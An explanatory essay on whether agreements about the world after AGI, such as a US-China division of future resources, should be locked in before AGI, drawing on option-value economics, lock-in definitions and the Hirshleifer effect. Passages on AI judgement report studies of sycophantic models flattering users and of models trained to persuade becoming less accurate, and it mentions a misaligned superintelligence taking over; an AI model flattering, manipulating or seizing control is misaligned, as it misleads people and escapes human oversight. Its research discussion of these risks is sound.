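# Should agreements about the world after AGI be locked in now, under deep uncertainty?

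## What a post-AGI agreement is and what locking it in means

A post-AGI agreement is one made before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, with main terms that apply afterwards. The parties may be states, companies or individuals, and the terms may concern money, territory, political power or the treatment of AI systems. In the case with the highest stakes, the United States and China could agree today on how to divide the resources that advanced AI will open up, while neither knows which of them will get ahead. Or they could wait until they know more about the technology, what there is to divide and what they want from it.

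Fin Moorhouse gives a numerical example of the argument for agreeing early in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose two countries each have 10 units of resources now. Without an agreement, one of them will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and both think the odds are even. With an agreement, each gets 5,000. The average outcome is practically the same either way (5,000.5 units against 5,000), so the agreement's only appeal is that it removes the chance of ending up with almost nothing. Once both sides know who has won, the winner has no reason to sign. Moorhouse compares this to insurance, which you can't buy after lightning has struck the house.

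The argument for waiting is that the two governments would be making a possibly permanent decision about who owns things they cannot yet describe, based on beliefs and values they might later reject.

### AGI, the intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage

AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary slightly in how much they require. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) makes the stronger assumption that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

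An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast technological progress once AI does most of the research, including research on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a period would probably fit a century of progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimated in early 2025 that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI effort equals human effort, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. After allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require a 10,000-fold increase in research effort over that decade. In their conservative scenario, AI supplies a ten-million-fold increase.

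Negotiating during such a period is hard because diplomats do not speed up along with the technology. At ten times the usual pace, talks that last five years span fifty years' worth of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at that speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. The winner in Moorhouse's example has such a lead. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether an actor has this advantage depends on its situation (a technology that could have let it conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now), and domination may require much more than the power to destroy. Nuclear-armed states can already threaten one another with destruction, but none dominates the rest.

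Post-AGI agreements are what *Law-Following AI 3* calls "pre-AGI agreements that require post-AGI performance". This definition excludes some well-known proposals. Michael Dickens, for instance, replying to Moorhouse on the EA Forum, would rather have the US and China agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely. That pact would mainly take effect when signed, not after AGI. An early deal is a narrower kind of post-AGI agreement, possible only while its parties do not know how things will turn out. The US-China division is an early deal. Someone who sells a claim on future wealth to spend the money now has also made a post-AGI agreement, but not an early deal, because the sale does not depend on anyone's ignorance.

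### When to agree, and how firmly

Locking in an early agreement means choosing both when to agree and how hard the agreement should be to change. Here are four ways the division between the US and China might go.

- Early and rigid: before AGI, the two governments settle on half each, for all time, and install automated enforcement that neither can switch off.
- Early and revisable: they sign on the same day, but the treaty covers only resources likely to be useful within the next twenty years, and it obliges them to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period. Moorhouse discusses a treaty of this sort, and mentions the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, with its provision for a review after thirty years, as a precedent.
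- Late and rigid: they sign nothing. One country wins, writes a constitution for the world and builds AI systems to enforce it without amendment.
- Late and revisable: they sign nothing, one country wins, and its legislature shares out the proceeds by ordinary statute, which the next legislature may repeal.

If the two governments know too little to choose well, that is a strong objection to the permanent half-and-half treaty. It is nearly as strong an objection to the winner's constitution, unless the winner has become much wiser in the meantime, and a much weaker one to the twenty-year treaty. If the bargain will no longer be possible once the winner is known, that is a reason to sign now, but it doesn't by itself justify making the terms permanent.

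But the choices affect each other. Moorhouse points out that if one party is much stronger when a fixed term runs out, the new terms will reflect its strength, and much of what the original agreement offered will be lost. Both parties can foresee this, so they may race for a better bargaining position before the agreement expires, and the agreement may unravel. A treaty that the winner can reopen at will gives the loser almost no protection. So an early deal must stay binding when relative power shifts, because that is the risk it exists to insure against, but it can be flexible about much else.

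Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a similar suggestion in a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the forum post that announced Moorhouse's paper. The parties would agree now on the general principles of the exchange and let "smarter and wiser actors" work out what those principles require. Cotton-Barratt asks why, if parties can write clauses that let wiser people void a bad deal later, they shouldn't leave the whole substance of the deal to those people. Cotton-Barratt also suspects that wise deals would look quite different from any that Moorhouse outlines, which is another reason to write down less.

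Waiting to decide may itself require an early agreement, so the choice is not simply between now and later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a pact not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for now, so that people can first use better AI to work out how to govern settlement.

### Two ways to define lock-in

In social science, lock-in means that a choice has become difficult to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists common causes, including sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) applies the idea to whole civilisations, where lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change.

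Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterward. Suppose an observer gives each of five possible world orders a 20% chance of prevailing in the end. If any event then leads the observer to give one of them 96% and the other four 1% each, the world order has been locked in, whether or not anyone intended it. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this standard, and so is the departure of many independent groups of settlers in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently infeasible.

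The probabilities Finnveden and his co-authors have in mind are those of a hypothetical, hyper-informed observer who has seen the histories of millions of civilisations like ours but still treats effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random. This lets them say that an institution is "50% likely to be very stable", meaning that we are unsure which of two forecasts the observer would make.

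They prefer this to Ord's definition because "impossible to change" doesn't specify who is unable to make the change. If an AI system has the power to make a certain change but never will because it was designed to dislike it, it is unclear whether the change is possible. Asking how likely the change is avoids this problem. But, as they admit, their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess from the settled habits of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument. Both make the future predictable. This gap matters here because rashness is the main complaint against early agreements.

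William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a state that nobody can escape. In some of the cases that worry him most, powerful people could change the way society runs but continue not to. Defining a locked-in state as one that very probably persists leaves open what counts as persisting. A society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust is never in the same state for long, yet it seems locked in to something. MacAskill's more important example is a contest between the US and China to become the global hegemon after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Whoever wins, the system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but the result of the contest could still make a lasting difference to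 how good the future is.

MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. He thinks there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other lasting effects, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction in it are matters of degree. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

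### Three test cases

Whether a treaty that any party may leave at a year's notice can lock anything in depends on what lock-in means. If it means that change is nearly impossible, the treaty locks in nothing. If it means a fall in uncertainty, the answer also depends on whether the parties can be expected to stay. When every party gains from staying and will continue to gain, an informed observer can predict that they will all stay, and the treaty may shape the long run as surely as one with no exit. But the observer will predict that a party about to acquire a decisive strategic advantage will leave, in which case the treaty has settled very little.

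An expiry date is less of a safeguard than it looks, because a treaty that lapses can still have permanent effects if something irreversible happens while it is in force. MacAskill describes a related process, "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure the next forty.

An agreement can lock in some of its features and leave others open to change, so one has to ask about each feature separately. Suppose AI systems are built to uphold a constitution and are checked against stored copies of the original text. They might in principle enforce it indefinitely. If the constitution requires them to carry out any amendment that citizens pass by a two-thirds vote, the amendment procedure is locked in, but citizens can still change the tax rate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe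 institutions that are stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions. They think that stability with a few endorsed exceptions, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, could plausibly be a good thing.

The last case is a division of star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun puts out enough energy in a minute to launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light, one for each reachable galaxy. They also think that a settled star system would be fairly easy to defend. If so, whoever gets a system first can keep it, so the first allocation persists. The division would be locked in under both definitions, because nobody could reverse it and it would predictably last, even if the owners later traded some systems.

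This case matters to the dispute between signing and waiting because it requires no agreement. MacAskill notes that under a rule of finders keepers, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins would keep what they took. If two governments decline to sign anything in order to keep the future open, a race may still close it. The lock-in also need not happen on a single date. Finnveden and his co-authors think that a dominant group could begin with enough stability for a few decades and add to it as its technology improved and as it made up its mind.

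### Three kinds of ignorance

People on both sides of the dispute call the future after AGI "uncertain", but they don't always mean the same thing. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, Cullen O'Keefe's legal report for the Center for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three ways the parties to an agreement may be ignorant.

O'Keefe uses "uncertainty" to mean not knowing which of several known outcomes will occur, as with a coin toss. Indeterminacy is not knowing what the possible outcomes are. His example is a die in an opaque bag with an unknown number of sides, where a seven may or may not be possible. Unfamiliarity is having little idea what an outcome will be like, even if I know it will happen. I would be in that position if I were told I was about to be sent to Uzbekistan, where I have never been.

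A contract can easily deal with the coin by including one term for heads and another for tails. In the US-China case, the parties might agree that whichever country wins must hand over half, which covers both outcomes. As O'Keefe says, listing outcomes this way works only while the list is short. Ten independent yes-or-no questions about the future yield 1,024 combinations, and each extra term takes time, adds legal fees, and creates another chance for a court to misread the contract.

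With the die, the drafters can't list every outcome, because nobody can write a term for an outcome that has not occurred to them. A treaty of 1900 that divided the world's assets item by item would have left out the radio spectrum, which no one could legally own at the time. The first American spectrum auction raised more than $600 million, Moorhouse reports, and later ones have raised tens of billions. Drafters can add a clause for "all other cases", but they then have to choose what it should require without knowing what those cases are.

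The list can include unfamiliar outcomes, but it is hard to know what the agreement should say about them. For example, the US and China could list a future in which digital minds ask for political rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that giving each running copy one vote would hand most political power to whichever minds copy themselves fastest, even though the rule seems obvious at first. There may be many problems like this that nobody has noticed yet.

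An agreement can avoid listing every possibility by using a formula. *carving up the future*, an essay on early decisions about AI, discusses the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, which drew a line and gave Spain the west and Portugal the east. The line divided the territory without a list of what lay on either side, and an agreement to take "half each of whatever there turns out to be" would work the same way. O'Keefe quotes the legal scholar Richard Craswell on a contract to deliver 100 widgets on 1 July regardless of anything else that might happen. Such a contract is complete in the sense that it leaves no gaps, but only because it ignores everything the parties might learn before July. In a wartime California case that O'Keefe cites, a customer had rented a neon sign for a long term, and restrictions on lighting at night then made it useless. The contract was clear, but the customer would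 surely have signed a different one if he had foreseen the restrictions.

Decision theorists use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know how likely the possible outcomes are, or do not know what those outcomes are. O'Keefe calls the second case indeterminacy. The first can arise even when there are only a few known outcomes. The US and China, for example, may agree that one of them will win but have no sound basis for saying that the odds are even. Moorhouse's example assumes two known outcomes, agreed odds and resources that both sides can count, so it shows what an early agreement is worth to people in that position. The objection that it is too soon to choose comes mostly from people who think that the two governments face deep uncertainty instead.

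## Why later decisions may be better informed, and why they may not be

Fin Moorhouse defends some early deals, but he begins the Forethought paper by acknowledging that many people disagree. They would put off any consequential or long-lasting agreement until they know much more about the world after an intelligence explosion and have thought hard about their own beliefs and values. Their argument has four premises.

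1. Facts that nobody knows today will come to light.
2. Reflection, and advice from AI, will improve people's judgement.
3. The choice will still be open.
4. Whoever makes the choice will act on the better knowledge, and for everyone's benefit.

The argument depends on all four. Discovering the best division of resources between the US and China is useless if one of them has already taken everything, or if the government that makes the discovery doesn't want to share.

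### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the first economic model of the value of waiting in 1974. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates it in its simplest form. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. The planner doesn't know what either use will be worth in the second period, but will find out when that period begins.

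If the planner develops now, the second period brings whatever development turns out to be worth. If the planner preserves the land now, he can look at the facts and then take the better of the two uses. Call the second-period benefits of preservation and development P and D. Someone who expects to learn can count on the average of the larger benefit, E[max(P, D)]. Someone who ignores the prospect of learning, and settles the second period in advance, can count only on the larger of the two averages, max(E[P], E[D]). The difference between them is the option value:

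E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The value of learning the facts before deciding is never negative, because a decision made with them can't do worse on average than the same decision made without them. That is true even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives figures for a forest that could become farmland. If the forest proves valuable, keeping it yields 320, while clearing it later yields 140. If it proves to be worth little, keeping it yields 60, while clearing it later still yields 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to learn the forest's value and then choosing the better option is worth 230 on average, 40 more, because the forest can still be cleared if it proves to be worth little.

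Waiting also means going without the benefits of development in the meantime. *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023) gives formulas for this trade-off. To illustrate, suppose that clearing a plot brings 1 unit in the first period and 4 units after that, but destroys a habitat worth either 10 units or nothing. If the planner must make a final decision today, clearing is better on average as long as the chance that the habitat is valuable is below 50%. If the planner can wait one period and find out, clearing today is better only when that chance is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 50%, the planner should wait and reconsider the project later, even though clearing today has a positive expected value.

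Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year as Arrow and Fisher, starting from a proposal to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect. Laboratory subjects seem to grasp the point without the mathematics. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report that their data strongly support Henry's result.

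The option's value varies a lot from case to case. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the compensation people wanted for deciding now, instead of after a year in which they could learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

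Signing a permanent half-and-half treaty between the US and China is like clearing the forest, so option value counts against it. But the chance to sign may not last, whereas a forest left alone will still be there next year. Climate policy, which the OECD chapter discusses, is a closer parallel. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better science, but the warming that occurs during the wait may be irreversible too. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, argues more generally that keeping one's options open is a matter of degree, since delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether.

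### When the prospect of learning does not favour waiting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whatever the planner does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, looks at the reverse case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, so the planner learns nothing by waiting.

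The US and China will find out which of them is ahead in AI whether or not they sign a post-AGI agreement. But they may not find out whether their inspectors can detect cheating, or whether their publics will put up with the inspectors, until they have lived under an agreement. This favours a small early treaty over none, though it doesn't favour a permanent one.

The OECD chapter acknowledges that some ignorance may never go away, in which case delay gains nothing. It also concludes that when nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, waiting can still help if the probabilities become clearer. Deep uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait only if we expect it to decrease, and during an intelligence explosion it might instead grow. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, it will answer many of today's questions but raise others that nobody has thought of yet, and a government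 that waits for the uncertainty to be resolved might never decide.

Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) compares people who face the same uncertainty today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. If the choice is all or nothing, someone who would avoid the irreversible option when expecting to learn little will also avoid it when expecting to learn more. Expecting to learn more also leads a planner to pave over less farmland, and leads a manufacturer who must order machines before knowing the product's price to place a smaller first order.

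It does not always hold for savings. Epstein imagines someone who divides a fixed sum among three periods. This person invests whatever is left after the second period at an uncertain return, and gets some news about that return before deciding how much to spend in the second period. Spending in the first period is irreversible, so saving is the more flexible choice.

The prospect of better information gives this saver a reason to save more, because they will be able to invest more wisely, and a reason to save less, because investing wisely will leave them better off later from any given sum. The balance depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra wealth loses its value to someone. At a value of 1, every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Above 1, each doubling is worth less than the one before, and below 1 it is worth more. Epstein proved that the prospect of learning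 raises first-period saving when relative risk aversion is below 1, makes no difference at exactly 1, and lowers saving above 1. So a sufficiently cautious person who expects better information will spend more now, which is the irreversible choice.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that others inferred too much from Epstein's condition. When the condition holds, it shows in which direction the prospect of learning shifts the first decision, but the irreversibility effect may still hold when the condition fails. They think the real exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift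 consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings model, this unwillingness is equivalent to high risk aversion.

The theory is clearest for a treaty that must settle either everything permanently or nothing. The more its parties expect to learn, the weaker the case for signing. The theory is less clear when they can choose how much to commit. Two very cautious governments that expect excellent advice in ten years might reasonably bind a larger share of future resources today, because they trust themselves to manage the rest well. This is an analogy with a model of household saving, and I wouldn't put much weight on it, but it shows that expecting to know more later is not by itself a reason to commit less now.

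### Reflection, long and short

Knowing more facts is different from judging better. People who insure a house that never burns down may wish they had kept the premium, but they made no mistake. Moorhouse worries that the parties to early deals will later find fault with their reasoning, regardless of how things turned out. Someone might trade away a claim to future resources because they couldn't imagine wanting more than they had, and later think of many uses for those resources. Or they might act on a moral view they later reject.

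In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on global problems, William MacAskill said that companies are trying to build AGI without any picture of a good society in which people live alongside trillions of AI systems. He said that he, as a moral philosopher, had "no clue" what one would look like.

The most ambitious proposal for closing this gap is the long reflection, which Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. It would then take as long as it needed to work out which kind of future is best before doing anything momentous and irreversible. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill doubts that anything like a long reflection will happen, but treats it as an ideal that societies could approach by staying open to moral argument and experiment.

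The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 blog post, *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argues that irreversible change comes from millions of small choices about work, family, technology and custom, as well as from a few dramatic decisions. Within a few decades, the small choices add up to something nobody could practically reverse. In his view, preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. The people doing the reflecting would also grow used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it the right way to live. If ending the period required a broad consensus, a minority could keep it going forever.

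If Hanson is right, the long reflection could itself be locked in. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem in what he calls the lock-in paradox, where a society may have to lock in some of its own institutions and ideas to prevent a group from permanently locking in that group's values. People would have to agree in advance on the rules of the long reflection, including how it ends, and that early agreement would have very high stakes.

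Hanson's objection is much weaker against a pause on one kind of action. He allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. The pact MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest against launching probes to other star systems would be such a pause, and it would not require anyone to stop change in the rest of society.

A shorter period of reflection still has to fit into the time available, and people will not think faster just because technology advances faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis and believed that the Americans would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours.

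### Does AI improve people's judgement?

AI that thinks faster than people might make up for the shortage of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve human reasoning on balance. It could check facts and arguments, anticipate the effects of policies, and talk through a difficult question for as long as anyone wanted. It could also build a record of correct forecasts and other verifiable answers, and so earn some trust on questions where people can't verify the answers.

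MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment, published in 2024, that supports this. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, argue against the evidence each person gave. These short conversations lowered people's confidence in the theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months.

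In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. Some had an assistant designed to follow the methods of the best human forecasters. Others had one designed to be overconfident and tend to ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions. Both groups with the stronger models were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Since the badly designed assistant also helped, it's hard to credit the whole improvement to the quality of the advice.

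Persuasion is more worrying. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the listener. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate.

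AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

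MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in an open market will prefer honest models, so competition will favour honesty. But participants in Cheng's study preferred the flattering model. Perhaps users would change their minds after flattery had harmed them, but two governments negotiating over the long-run future might not get a second chance.

These experiments used models much weaker than today's, on questions much smaller than how to divide the resources of the solar system. I take from them that AI can improve or damage judgement, and that much depends on what its developers train it to do. With the wrong instructions, a more capable adviser would presumably be worse than a less capable one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the opposite danger, that people who know how persuasive AI has become will refuse to listen to any of its arguments, even good ones. Society might then ignore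 the discoveries that justified waiting.

Governments may not use the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials can already consult impartial experts but choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideology. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill expected companies to turn to AI quickly and governments much more slowly, because of privacy concerns and procurement rules. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members working in shifts. MacAskill thought this was possible but unlikely to come close to what would be needed.

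### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

Some people think the only preparation worth making is to align AI, which means making sure it does what people intend. They argue that a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make human agreements irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one what to do about everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, they see limited value in people searching for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They would also mostly postpone preparing for nanotechnology and tools for reshaping people's preferences, because they expect both to arrive late.

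But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group inside a government or company might use moderately capable AI to seize power. More capable AI would not help later, because the group would control that too. Similarly, AI may be able to distort public debate before anyone can use it to work out how to protect that debate.

Another difficulty is that governments are already setting precedents. Their norms for autonomous weapons, for example, could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected that states would probably reach major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and they pointed out that the last significant one had lasted nearly sixty years with almost no change. This is a reason to take part early, but also a reason for caution, because a mistaken rule could last for decades even if no one intended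 it to be permanent.

Some preparations take years. Treaties need negotiating, politicians serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn a subject before they can judge advice about it. If the wrong people hold office when superintelligence arrives, it may be too late to replace them. Some opportunities for agreement also close over time. Today nearly everyone in the US might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain that power, those people will resist the restrictions. The opportunity for the bargain between the US and China could close for the same reason.

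Most of these are reasons to start work early, not to settle the terms early. A government can train officials, draft treaties and buy secure AI systems without committing to any division of resources. Only the closing of opportunities gives the parties a reason to sign before they know more, and only for terms they could not agree on later.

Delay has another disadvantage, which is that many decisions will need making at once. Heyes and Kapur's paper is mainly about this problem. It considers a planner who can carry out only so many projects at a time while new ones keep arriving. A project the planner puts off has to compete with the new arrivals, so the planner may never return to it, even after learning that it was a good idea, or may return to it only by delaying something else. Heyes and Kapur show that this creates a bonus for deciding early, which they call "keeping the desk clear",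 and which offsets some of the option value of waiting.

The bonus grows with the expected importance of future projects. An intelligence explosion would produce a rapid series of very important ones, which is a reason to settle a few agreements beforehand. Most governments would probably find it difficult to negotiate ownership of the solar system while handling an emergency over new biological weapons. But the bonus shrinks if future decisions are also likely to improve with delay, because the planner will then postpone more of them and have time for the earlier ones. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

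### Who will be deciding

The motives of later deciders matter as much as what they will know and whether they will still have a choice. A simple example with illustrative numbers shows why.

Suppose there are two possible rules for the world after AGI and two equally likely ways the world could turn out. In each world, a different rule is worth 10 and the other is worth 0. Choosing today is a guess, worth 5 on average. If waiting makes it possible to identify the right rule 80% of the time, choosing later is worth 8 on average, so the option value of waiting is 3.

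Now suppose that the people who choose later will serve everyone only with probability *g*, and will otherwise serve themselves, with a result worth 0 to everybody else. Waiting is then worth 8*g* on average, so it beats choosing now, which is worth 5, only if *g* exceeds 0.625. Even if later deciders were certain to find the right rule, waiting would be worth 10*g*, and *g* would still have to exceed 0.5. If the chance that they will serve themselves is at least 0.5, better knowledge cannot make waiting better than choosing now.

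The chance that the choice is still open affects the value of waiting in the same way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that later deciders will get to choose at all. If they do, suppose there is a 75% chance that they will serve everyone and an 80% chance that they will pick the right rule. If failure at any point is worth 0, waiting is worth 10 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 4.8, which is slightly less than a blind guess today. Waiting is therefore the worse option in this case, even though each premise of the argument for delay is probably true.

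Nobody can measure *g*, but Anton Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* gives reasons to expect it to fall. Leicht assumes that some years will pass between the widespread use of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, and argues that politics in those years may be too disturbed for sensible decisions. AI that can replace remote workers would put many white-collar employees out of work, including young and wealthy people with political influence, and the backlash could produce radical policies. Countries without access to the best systems would fall behind economically, and some might attack before a rival became too strong. He thinks fear of a rival's technological progress has led states to do this before, in cases such as Japan and Russia in 1904 and Germany in 1914. Slow-moving legislatures would have to respond to all this with little understanding of the technology.

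Leicht thinks it premature to write detailed policy for superintelligence when so little is known about it, and expects workable proposals to become possible only after AGI is in wide use. For now, he would rather protect the conditions for making good decisions by limiting the harm to employment, spreading access to advanced AI among countries, and helping governments understand it. This amounts to waiting while trying to raise *g*. He acknowledges that his argument applies less well if superintelligence follows AGI within months, because there would be little time in between for politics to break down or for anyone to make better policy.

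The example also favours choosing early by assuming that a rule chosen today will bind whoever is in power later, including people who would rather serve themselves. If those people could discard it, the early rule would be worth 5 only when later deciders were well disposed, or 5*g* on average. Waiting, worth 8*g*, would then be better for any *g* above zero. If the rule instead had an even chance of surviving self-serving rulers, waiting would be better when *g* exceeded about 0.45. So distrust of future rulers supports an early agreement only to the extent that the agreement would restrain them.

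## Power-sharing agreements that depend on not knowing who will win

An early power-sharing deal resembles insurance, which nobody can buy after the fire. Once the parties know who will win, they can no longer make such a deal, even if they are better informed by then, as people who favour waiting expect.

Two farmers can insure each other by pooling their harvests. One farms a hillside and the other a valley. In a wet year, the hillside yields 100 sacks of grain and the flooded valley yields 25. In a dry year, the yields are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely. The numbers come from an abstract example in Moorhouse's Forethought paper, in which each party values r units at √r, so an extra unit matters less to someone who already has many. Without pooling, each farmer's expected value is ½√100 + ½√25 = 7.5, the same as from a guaranteed 56.25 sacks. With pooling, each gets 62.5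 sacks whatever the weather. Each is better off by the equivalent of 6.25 guaranteed sacks, although the total harvest is the same.

If a perfect weather forecast comes out before the farmers agree, the one about to have the good year will no longer want to pool, so there will be no deal. Given the odds they faced before the forecast, both would have been better off if it had come out after they signed.

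### The Hirshleifer effect

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explained in general terms how information can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to the community. In his numerical example, everyone owns the same claims to corn, which pay 200 units in the likelier of two possible states of nature and 80 in the other. Someone who secretly learns that the likelier state is coming can sell the claims that are about to become worthless, at the old price, and buy claims to another 133 units in the likelier state. But if everyone learns it together, prices adjust at once and each person ends up with the corn they already had claims to.

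Public news harms people whose holdings differ, as the two farmers' do. An announcement before they trade will make some richer and others poorer, and nobody knows in advance which they will be. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to stay silent until they had finished trading. Economists call this loss of insurance through early information the Hirshleifer effect. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk sharing with private and public information*, describe it as the conventional view of efficient risk sharing.

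The harm is easy to miss if one looks only at totals. Schlee (2001) proved in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy's demand matches that of one imaginary person who owns all its wealth. Yet that person is indifferent to the information, presumably because someone who owns everything doesn't care how it is divided.

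Hirshleifer also showed that this effect has limits. If people have already traded to the positions they want, a later announcement does them no harm, so the farmers can safely read the forecast once they have signed. If the forecast comes earlier, while they can still choose what to plant, it will help them choose well, which may be worth more than the insurance they lose. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects in a single economy, where public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but stops them from sharing the risk. It describes conditions under which even free and precise information leaves society worse off.

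News about AI could destroy a bargain or help both sides. If the US and China learn that China has pulled ahead, they learn mostly who will own the resources of the future, which could destroy a bargain. If they learn that a planned system is unsafe, both can act on it. So the Hirshleifer effect is a reason to sign before learning who is winning, but not a reason to sign before learning whether the technology is safe.

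### From a principle to a share

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on collaboration, Bostrom feared that teams racing to build superintelligence would neglect safety to win. He wanted them to start collaborating early, while none of them knew who would gain more from it. But so early on, few people think the matter is important enough to negotiate over.

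For that stage Bostrom suggested promoting the "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity, guided by widely held ethical ideals. A government or company gives up little by endorsing the principle, because it promises nobody a definite share, but for the same reason it would settle few arguments about shares. One participant in the reading group predicted that everyone would support the principle beforehand and that whoever got ahead would then refuse to share.

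Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe such agreements as a form of insurance. Nobody is sure who will create advanced AI, or when or where, and most people value extra wealth less the more they have, so most would gain from a scheme that redistributed some of the proceeds. The three think power is similar, because most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's.

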